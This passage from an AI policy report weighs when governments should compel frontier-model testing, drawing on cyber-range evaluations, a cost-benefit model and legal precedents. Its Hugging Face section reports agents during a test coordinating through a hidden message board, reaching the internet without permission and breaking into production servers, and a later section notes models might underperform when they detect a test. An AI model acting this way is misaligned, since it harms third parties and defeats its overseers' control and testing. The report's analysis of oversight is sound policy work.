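Caputo feared that many more companies would build frontier models once scale mattered less. This hasn't obviously happened among the leaders, since the European Commission found only about 10 companies to send its safety questions to. But others are catching up faster. AISI found that an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If later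 models reach the same ability with less computation, a fixed threshold will eventually miss some of them.

Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models deserve attention, but it is a weak indicator of which are dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the common initial metric for finding models that need closer evaluation. The paper also recommends building safety margins into thresholds. For a compute threshold, this means setting it below the level at which officials expect danger and accepting that they will test some harmless models.

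### Who measures capability?

A test score is much closer to what an authority wants to know, but someone has to run the test first. For an unreleased model, that is usually the developer or someone the developer has invited.

If a high score leads to a compulsory government test, the developer has a reason to want a low one. It could give the model less time, fewer tools or poor instructions, and accurately report that the model failed. Outside evaluators are more independent, but Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of control over the terms. An evaluator that depends on a company for access to its next model may hesitate to publish something damaging about the current one.

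Governments can avoid the problem when a model is already public. British and American testers did so in July 2026 with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes measurements of how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The testers could not have done this with a model that only its developer can run.

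The choice of score matters too. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model as one no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. This definition keeps up with the technology, but they admit that it would miss a narrow system, such as one trained on biological data, that could be dangerous in its own field but poor at everything else. It also depends on a model's rank, so a model that can break into company networks today may no longer count as frontier AI in two years, even though it will still have that ability. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers and letting technically skilled regulators quickly exempt models that a trigger covers by mistake.

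### What AISI found in April and May 2026

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, revealed something earlier evidence could not have established. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a multi-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

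A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and took over a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An authority that used release dates or compute thresholds to decide when to retest could easily have missed this improvement in Mythos Preview, because the model kept its name and was presumably about the same size.

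Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also substantially exceeded both of AISI's earlier estimates of the trend in hacking ability. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models' results reflected a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

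Anthropic gave AISI access voluntarily. If AISI had needed to show danger first, it could have pointed to Opus 4.6, which got halfway through the attack, and to the general trend. That evidence would probably have met a low standard like the "more-than-theoretical basis" that Judge Wald accepted for chemicals. It would not have met a requirement to show that the new model could take over a network, because no model had yet done so.

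A more recent result shows that a predecessor can be an even poorer guide. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

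These tests do not show that the models could break into any real company. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error let the models reach some internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, so the difference between the generations seems real.

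### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident can be the most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, copies of its models working by themselves on long tasks, could exploit software flaws. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were looking for ways to pass the test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

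There had been warning signs for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

- **12 May:** an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software tool, which they later use as a message board.
- **26 May:** an agent gets onto the internet without permission. An internal team notices such activity in late May.
- **11 July:** agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
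- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects it to its own models, and says so publicly the next day.

Axios adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff traced it to agents using the message board but decided not to stop the evaluation.

Before 16 July, an outside authority would have had no public evidence of any of this. OpenAI had some of that evidence seven weeks earlier. A duty to report such signs might have helped, but a company can only report dangers it has recognised, and OpenAI says the leaders handling a security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating.

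The model mainly responsible was also an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a testing requirement triggered by release would not have applied to it. A compute trigger might have, since OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only if the law covered models still in development.

After an incident, the developer still controls much of the evidence. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the signs from May and June, though OpenAI disclosed them in its own report.

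A model involved in an incident is rarely harmless, so an incident is a good reason to test that developer's models quickly. But incidents are a poor general threshold because most dangerous models will not have caused one yet. Using them as a threshold may also discourage honesty if the companies that disclose the most are the first to face compulsory tests.

### A simple model of the trade-off

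The following calculation is this report's own illustration. It compares testing every model in a class with testing only those for which the authority can first make a case-specific showing. A model is "dangerous" here if it will cause harm unless a test reveals the danger and somebody acts on the result.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that a model is dangerous | 5% |
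| s | Chance that a test of a dangerous model detects the danger | 80% |
| H | Harm averted by detecting it | $1 billion or $100 million |
| c | Cost of a test | $5 million |
| t | Share of dangerous models that pass the showing, so the test goes ahead | 60% |
| f | Share of safe models that pass the showing | 10% |
| g | Cost of deciding whether a model passes | $0.2 million |

Requiring a showing is better than testing every model when:

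(1 − p)(1 − f)c > p(1 − t)(sH − c) + g

The left side is what the showing saves by not testing safe models. The right side is the loss from leaving some dangerous models untested, plus the cost of making the decision.

Suppose there are 100 models, five of them dangerous. Testing all of them costs $500 million and finds four of the dangerous ones. If a preliminary showing is required first, the authority tests three dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. This costs about $82.5 million, including the cost of the decisions, but finds only 2.4 dangerous models on average.

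If each detection averts $1 billion of harm, testing every model is better than requiring a preliminary showing first by about $11.8 million per model. If each detection averts $100 million, requiring the showing is better by about $2.6 million per model, and testing every model costs more than the harm it prevents. The two policies break even when each detection averts about $261 million. Below about $34 million, even the tests that follow a showing aren't worth their cost.

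Most of these numbers are guesses, but the cost of a test can be roughly estimated. Brundage and colleagues put AISI's funding at £66 million a year, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. If AISI had received that amount in both years and spent it all on those studies, they would have cost an average of at most £4.4 million each. AISI also did other research, so it probably spent less than that per system, though developers had their own costs. Running the model is a tiny part of the expense. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, a network that took months of skilled work to build.

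The value of H is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's draft bill uses $1 billion of damage as a threshold for blocking a model, but H is an average over everything that might happen. If a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a detection would prevent it, H is $1 billion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, but its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is a good reason to set H well below the worst case but not to set it near zero, because safeguards may have stopped some attacks and one launch without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters.

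The break-even point moves a long way when the other assumptions change:

| Change to the example | A showing is better if H is below |
| --- | --- |
| None | $261 million |
| Only 1% of models are dangerous | $1.34 billion |
| Half of models are dangerous | $19 million |
| 90% of dangerous models pass the showing | $1.03 billion |
| 30% of dangerous models pass the showing | $152 million |
| The test detects only 40% of dangers | $522 million |
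| The test costs $0.5 million | $15 million |
| The test costs $50 million | $2.7 billion |

Whether a preliminary showing is worthwhile depends heavily on the cost of the test. If the test is a cheap round of queries, requiring a showing first is worthwhile only if the harm at stake is fairly small. A showing before a very expensive test can be worthwhile even when billions of dollars are at risk.

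Which models are covered matters just as much, and a compute trigger can help here despite its faults. If it covers only the few most capable models, a larger share of them will be dangerous, so there is less reason to require a preliminary showing as well. A showing becomes more attractive when the trigger covers hundreds of ordinary models, but narrowing the trigger also becomes more attractive in that case.

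### What the calculation leaves out

If a test gave thieves a one in 1,000 chance of stealing a model worth $10 billion, the expected loss would be $10 million, twice the cost of the test. Adding that loss to c would raise the break-even point to about $808 million. The theft of a dangerous model could also harm the public, since whoever holds the stolen copy can remove its safeguards. Testing by simple queries carries little of this risk.

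**Accidents during testing.** The attack on Hugging Face happened during a capability test, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. An authority that tests every model runs this risk more often than one that requires a preliminary showing first, but if developers would have run similar tests anyway, much of the risk would exist without a legal order. Securely isolating the tests would probably reduce the risk more than requiring a showing would.

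The formula assumes that a safe model always passes its test. Suppose that 5 percent of safe models wrongly fail, and that each mistake costs the developer $100 million in lost sales. This adds $5 million to the average cost of testing a safe model and raises the break-even point to about $528 million. A mistake could cost far more if officials reacted as they did to Fable 5. The harm depends on what the authority can do after a failed test, so a second test before any restriction would reduce it.

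A test before release keeps a useful product off the market for a few weeks. Requiring a preliminary showing first delays the test, and if the model is already in use, people may be harmed while officials are still gathering evidence. A finding also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. Open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind, so by the end of a six-month dispute, anyone could be able to download a model with the same ability.

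**Missed dangers.** The chance that a test detects a danger varies and will not always be 80 percent. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. The newer version succeeded the following month. Detection also depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, the test allows. Performance on The Last Ones was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

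A test that misses a danger can be worse than no test if customers or officials relax after a good result. This weakens the case for testing everything quickly with tools nobody has had time to improve. It also weakens the case for requiring a preliminary showing, because the evidence for a showing often comes from the same kinds of test.

The example assumes that the showing could be made for 60 percent of dangerous models whatever the law says. But developers, like chemical companies, would have a reason not to look for evidence that could be used against them. If the share fell to 30 percent, the break-even point would drop to $152 million. Also, the more carefully a company investigated its own models, the more likely it would be to face inspection.

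**What testers learn from safe models.** AISI could recognise the jump in April only because it had run the same simulated attack on older, weaker models. Most of them posed little danger and would probably not have met any serious threshold for mandatory testing. The formula counts every test of a harmless model as a waste, but without those results the testers would not have known that Mythos Preview's ability to take over a small network was new.

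## Should a public authority face a lower threshold than a private claimant?

An authority that tests AI models to prevent harm should be able to start with less evidence than a private claimant needs, because it has to act before anyone gets hurt. This justifies a lower threshold for a hacking test that every large model must take, but not when an official singles out one company or wants a copy of its weights, since the state can use the results in ways no litigant can.

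Public and private demands for testing can both rely on state power. In *Delegating Procedure*, Shapiro (2018) challenges the assumption that civil procedure gives private parties little of this power, and includes subpoenas among his examples. A hospital that gets a court to order a test is using the government's power to punish refusal. Because the developer faces the state either way, the threshold should depend on who directs that power, for what purpose and within what limits.

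### The case for a lower public threshold

A private claimant normally needs an injury to sue, while a regulator exists partly to prevent injuries. If officials had to wait for a hospital to lose its patient records before they could test a model's hacking ability, the test would come too late to protect that hospital. This is a sound reason for a lower threshold, but it depends on the purpose of the test rather than on who runs it. An agency that investigates last month's break-in to decide whom to fine is dealing with past harm, much as a plaintiff does, and a court could fairly expect it to have some evidence about the company. Private lawsuits can also prevent harm, because the risk of having to open their files to an opponent gives other companies a reason to obey the law. Private plaintiffs brought about 90 percent of federal antitrust cases between 1975 and 2012.

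A regulator can also choose its targets by a neutral rule, whereas a plaintiff sues whoever it blames, but regulators don't always use such a rule. *Administrative Investigations* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) describes the Federal Trade Commission's pursuit of LabMD, a medical testing company. A cybersecurity firm had exploited a weakness in LabMD's systems. After LabMD declined to hire the firm, the firm reported the breach to the commission, allegedly including some false information. During the investigation, LabMD's revenue halved in a year and its insurers refused to renew its policies. The company closed in January 2014.

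Even a written rule can be biased. The Internal Revenue Service admitted in 2013 that it had searched applications for tax-exempt status for politically loaded words, including "Tea Party" and "progressive", and then given the matching applications closer scrutiny. Officials can apply such a list consistently and still single people out for their opinions. Neutral selection therefore supports a lower threshold only if the criteria relate to danger and someone outside the agency can check them. A compute threshold meets both conditions fairly well, because an official can't easily move it to catch one company without catching its rivals.

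Officials owe duties of confidentiality, but so do the lawyers and experts in a private case when a judge orders it. Officials' duties may also do little to stop information from spreading within the government. Gavoor and Platt note that the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies share records about individuals, has exceptions for "routine use" and for civil or criminal law enforcement. Confidentiality duties also don't prevent hacking. A testing agency could end up holding secrets from every leading developer, while a litigant usually has secrets from only one.

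The last argument is that public officials, unlike private claimants, don't pocket any of a settlement. The economist Steven Shavell and the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson have both warned that private parties may sue more than is good for society because they pursue their own gain. But Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner, who study public enforcement, argue that some agencies can keep all or part of what they win, and that large awards also improve an agency's reputation and can increase its budget. An AI testing agency would have no awards to win, but it might well get more attention and money after an alarming result than after a reassuring one.

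Private litigants also bear costs that agencies don't. They pay for their own case, and a defendant can answer a burdensome request with one of its own. In 2015, a federal court enforced the National Labor Relations Board's demands for documents from McDonald's. The company said it would have to produce 160,000 pages at a cost of over $1 million, in a dispute where its liability would be at most $50,000. A private plaintiff would struggle to justify such a request under the proportionality rule.

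Voters can at least punish a government that abuses its powers, and Congress can question its officials. *Regulatory Pluralism Empirical Analysis* (2023) concludes that Congress oversees agency investigations effectively, because those investigations eventually inform regulatory policy. Such oversight makes it more reasonable to trust agencies with a low threshold, but it often comes too late to help the company. Members of Congress asked for the evidence behind the Fable 5 order six days after the order had taken the model offline.

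Only the prevention argument therefore supports a lower public threshold by itself. The others depend on how a legislature designs the agency.

### The case for an equal or higher threshold

A plaintiff who wins can get money or a court order, whereas a government can fine the developer, ban the model and prosecute the staff, and it may use the same test results for all three. Gavoor and Platt cite the case of Mathew Martoma, who worked at the hedge fund SAC Capital. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave prosecutors every document it had obtained from SAC through civil discovery, and its lawyers interviewed a dozen witnesses with them. Agencies can thus collect evidence under the weak standard for a subpoena and pass it to officials who would otherwise need a warrant. The results of a safety test could similarly become evidence that executives had lied about a model's abilities.

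An intelligence agency, unlike a hospital suing over an attack, may also be tempted to use a test for its own operations. If the National Security Agency tests a model and the model discovers a flaw in widely used software, the agency could tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret and exploit it.

Governments can also use tests to punish companies they dislike. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If politicians choose the head of a testing body on such grounds, developers have reason to worry about how that body will choose its targets. An investigation can harm a company even if it finds nothing. Gavoor and Platt note that when news of antitrust investigations broke in 2019, Facebook's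 shares fell 7.5 percent and Amazon's 4.6 percent.

The developer may also have to go through the investigation without a judge overseeing it. Courts generally refuse to review an investigation until the agency has made a final decision, and Gavoor and Platt argue that a challenge may be pointless by then. Most companies comply with a subpoena without contesting it in court, because they will have to deal with the same regulator again. A defendant in a private lawsuit has a judge from the start and little reason to stay on good terms with the plaintiff.

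Gavoor and Platt think the Supreme Court should consider requiring probable cause for administrative warrants, a stricter standard than the neutral inspection plan it accepted in *Camara*, the housing inspection case. Probable cause would suit AI testing badly. It requires a police officer to have good reason to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, but building a model that can attack a network isn't generally a crime. An authority could therefore have excellent evidence that a model was dangerous and still have no offence to investigate.

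Gavoor and Platt acknowledge that often only the company has evidence of a violation. They also concede that nobody can know the full extent of agencies' investigations, because agencies rarely report them. Their examples are good evidence that abuse happens, but not that it is common enough to justify such a high threshold for every test.

### Which of these worries would a showing answer?

Requiring officials to offer evidence about a particular model before testing it would spare some harmless models from testing and prevent some searches for unrelated information. If officials have to explain why they suspect that a model can break into networks, they will find it harder to use the test to ask about its political opinions. A statutory list of dangers would achieve much of the same.

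Requiring a showing gives much less protection against political targeting, because an official who wants to target a particular company can usually find some evidence. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably have met a low threshold. The developer's main complaint was that officials acted on a report about one company's model without looking for similar weaknesses in others. Neutral selection addresses that complaint directly. If an incident justifies an extra test for one model, the authority can run the same test on comparable models, which also shows whether the first one is unusual.

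**Limits on use** are a better answer to the fear of prosecution and espionage, because an agency with good reasons to run a test can still misuse the results. Gavoor and Platt suggest that courts exclude material from a criminal case against the company that produced it, unless investigators could have obtained it under the Fourth Amendment's criminal standard. A testing law could adopt that rule and also bar intelligence agencies from using the model, or any flaws it discovers, in their operations. The law would need an exception for imminent danger so that testers could report an attack in progress, but Congress would have to write it narrowly, because a broad exception could make the limits meaningless.

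Whether a thief can get into the government's computers depends on secure handling, not on evidence of danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Public testers could work the same way.

Requiring the authority to justify a test before it can begin adds to the delay. A deadline for finishing the test limits that delay, as long as the authority has enough staff and the deadline is paused while the developer withholds access.

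Precompliance review, which lets a company challenge a demand before it faces penalties, addresses the concern about acting without a judge, but it is hard to combine with neutral selection. New York City requires companies that send cars to passengers to hand over drop-off details for every ride. When one of them, Wheely, sued, the trial judge held that the rule was lawful partly because companies could challenge it in a state court before they faced penalties. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Wheely's appeal, argues that this review is meaningless because the rule covers every company's records all the time, so a judge has no particular request to narrow.

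The Chamber represents businesses and was supporting one side, but its point applies to AI. If a law orders the same test for every model above a compute threshold, a developer can't object that officials had no reason to choose its model. A reviewer would still have more to do than in Wheely's case, because the developer could dispute whether its model was above the threshold, whether the testers needed its weights, whether their computers were secure and whether an expert had worked for a rival. Precompliance review is therefore most useful for decisions that the law leaves to officials. A good law would leave them some decisions about access, even if it left them none about whom to test.

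### State attorneys general, complainants and private auditors

Some of the people who might seek a test are neither national regulators nor ordinary litigants.

State attorneys general have public powers and can demand information before they sue, but they share some incentives with private plaintiffs. Most are elected and benefit from the publicity of a large settlement, and states have sometimes hired private law firms for a share of the money recovered, as many did against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Dozens of attorneys general could each demand a test of the same model. There is a good case for letting them obtain existing test results as easily as a federal agency could, but a weak one for letting each run its own white-box test. The extra tests would increase the risk of the model being stolen and add little information about its dangers.

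Developers now have a better chance of taking a state demand to federal court. Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* discusses what recipients might gain from the April 2026 ruling for a New Jersey charity that refused to reveal its donors. But getting into court early doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The attorney general served the subpoena in 2023, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026) reported that in June 2026, after winning in the Supreme Court, the charity was back before a federal trial judge, asking the judge to block the demand. An AI developer would release several new models in that time. A testing law that relies on precompliance review should set a deadline for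 the reviewer as well as for the tester.

Article 89(2) of the EU's AI Act gives downstream firms, which build products on another company's model, a formal right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts, identify the rules the complainant thinks the developer broke, and explain why. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that the complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream firm and give the Commission enough information to assess the claim.

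The complaining firm therefore has to make a case-specific showing, although the Commission could test a systemic-risk model without one. This is sensible because a complaint is easy to make and could place a heavy burden on the developer. The complaint gives the firm no right to test the model or make the Commission test it. As a daily user, the firm may also understand the model better than officials do.

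The danger is that the firm may be a competitor as well as a customer. LabMD's troubles began with a company that had wanted its business, and the report against Fable 5 came from Amazon, which develops its own AI models. Regulators should not ignore such tips, because rivals often have the skill to find real problems. But regulators could require complainants to disclose their commercial interests, and could try to reproduce the finding with a few queries before demanding anything from the developer. Trying to reproduce a finding this way takes hours or days and would expose many exaggerated claims.

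Some American proposals would give private auditors public powers. The Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI license and oversee them. According to Transformer, developers would have to hire an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Under the related FRONTIER Act, an auditor's warning of imminent catastrophe could lead the commerce secretary to issue an emergency order against the model, so the auditor would in effect supply the evidence needed to justify the order.

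When a company pays its own auditor, the public has more reason to worry about a lenient test than the company has to worry about an unjustified one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a favourable firm, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose that governments create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accountants in the United States, with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. These measures also protect the developer, because a careless auditor with access to its model weights is as dangerous as a careless official.

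Congress probably couldn't avoid the Fourth Amendment by having private firms run compulsory tests. In *Skinner*, the case about testing railway workers, the Supreme Court applied the amendment even to tests that private railways carried out, because federal rules had encouraged those tests. A private auditor that examines a model on the government's orders should have to meet the same threshold as the government.

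### One attack on a hospital

Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. The hospital's investigators recover some of the attackers' code and part of a chat in which a named commercial model appears to have corrected that code. The hospital believes the model made the attack possible. The table assumes that the model's developer hasn't agreed to any test and that Congress has passed S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

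| Who wants the test | What they need | Must they link the model to the attack? | What they could get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital, suing the developer in a US federal court | Facts that make the developer's liability plausible, then a relevant and proportionate request | Yes | Usage records and a test of similar hacking tasks; access to the weights only with a stronger justification |
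| The European Commission | For a systemic-risk investigation, a model in that class and stated reasons for access; for a compliance test, insufficient answers to an information request | No, but the attack would supply a good reason | Access suited to the purpose of the test, up to the weights |
| A US agency with subpoena power | Authority from Congress, a legitimate purpose and a reasonably relevant demand | No | Existing records and test results; a new test only if its statute goes that far |
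| The Department of Energy, under S. 2938 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a need for the material to run the programme | No | Possibly the code, weights and training data, for any danger the programme studies |

The hospital has the hardest task even though it suffered the loss. The recovered chat connects the model to the attack, but the developer will say that criminals, not its software, caused the damage. The hospital would need evidence about the developer's own conduct, such as that it knew people were getting around its safeguards in this way and did nothing.

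A test might not answer the hospital's main question, which is whether the model corrected this code for these criminals. It can show only that the model is able to correct this kind of code. The developer's records of its users' conversations are much better evidence. The hospital might do better to sue the unidentified attackers first and ask the court for a subpoena for the account records. The rules also allow a subpoena to require tests of a third party's data, though a judge has to protect someone who isn't being sued from undue burden. If the criminals had downloaded an open-weight model, there would be no such records, but the hospital could test the model without anyone's permission.

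In Europe, the hospital could not use the complaint channel for downstream firms if it were only a victim of the attack. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, a more general form, excludes the rules for general-purpose models. Mishcon de Reya's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* reproduces Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models. If the hospital had built its own patient-information chatbot on the same model, it would probably count as a downstream firm and could complain, even though the chatbot had nothing to do with the attack.

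The hospital can still send its evidence to the Commission informally. Officials could then ask the developer about the incident or cite it as a reason to test the model's hacking ability. The evidence would be even more useful if the model were below the systemic-risk threshold, because the scientific panel could rely on it in a qualified alert, which might lead the Commission to put the model in the stricter class.

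A US agency could use the hospital's report to open an inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can issue a formal demand when it has reason to believe a company has information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. It might investigate whether the developer had misled customers about its safeguards, which would justify requesting internal test results. But it would need clearer authority to run three weeks of simulated attacks.

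The Department of Energy wouldn't need the hospital's evidence. If the model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the department could test it before the attack and perhaps help prevent the attack. If it had taken 9 × 10^25, the bill's testing programme wouldn't cover it, however convincing the recovered chat was. The EU's threshold would cover both models. A category trigger without a route for specific evidence is therefore a poor way to respond to incidents, even if it is a good way to organise routine tests.

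A lower threshold for the Department of Energy than for the hospital is easy to defend for a round of hacking tests, because the hospital wants money from one company while the department wants to know what a class of models can do. It is much harder to defend for access to the model's weights. Officials would be looking for the same ability in the same model as the hospital, and theft of the weights from a government laboratory would do at least as much damage as theft in the hospital's case.

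### Making the showing rise with the intrusion

A legislature doesn't have to choose one threshold for every public test. It could ask for very little before a round of queries and much more before officials take a copy of the weights or stop a release. A law built this way might have five steps:

| What the authority wants | What it must first establish | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary queries to a public model | Nothing | Nobody |
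| Queries to an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off | The model is in the class and due for a test under a published plan | A neutral reviewer, if the developer objects |
| Access to the model's internals on the developer's servers | A specific question that queries couldn't answer, and adequate security | A neutral reviewer, if the developer objects |
| A copy of the weights | The work can't be done on the developer's servers, and the government's own are secure enough | A judge, every time |
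| A temporary halt on release | Strong evidence that this model could cause severe harm | A judge, within days |

The first three steps follow the logic of tiered chemical testing. An incident could give a model priority for the second step but wouldn't by itself justify taking its weights. The halt, however, isn't a deeper form of testing. Officials with strong evidence from an attack might need a halt before they have examined the model's internals, and the law should let them ask for it directly. Sexton recommends that decisions to block a model have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, which also makes it safer to act on incomplete evidence.

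Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scheme for auditors, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how confident an audit allows people to be. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Higher levels require more access. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

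Their levels tie access to how much confidence people want, while the five steps tie it to what the authority can justify. Confidence is the better guide when a model could do enormous damage, because the public may want a thorough examination even if nothing looks wrong. But a law based only on confidence would let officials demand the deepest access to every important model without explaining why a lighter test wouldn't be enough.

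The best objection to a graduated design is that a dangerous model could pass the early steps by hiding what it can do. A developer might give testers a weakened version, or the model might underperform when it detects a test. The queries would then reveal nothing, and the authority would have no grounds for looking deeper, while an honest developer whose model performed well would face the more intrusive examination. Better auditing cannot solve this yet. Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels of assurance are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

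A legislature could reduce the problem by making unresolved doubt a sufficient reason to move up a step. Testers would have to explain why they couldn't trust a poor result, but they wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous. They might point out, for instance, that the model did much worse than its predecessor or that the developer wouldn't let them retrain it. This helps when concealment leaves evidence, but a careful deception might not leave any.

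The authority could also select some models at random for a deep examination, regardless of the query results. If it drew one model in ten, a developer with five models would have a 41 percent chance of facing at least one examination. If it drew one in four, the chance would rise to 76 percent. Officials would not need grounds for suspicion and could not single out a company they dislike, but outsiders would see the internals of some harmless models. Random selection would deter deception only if the deeper tests were good enough to detect it.
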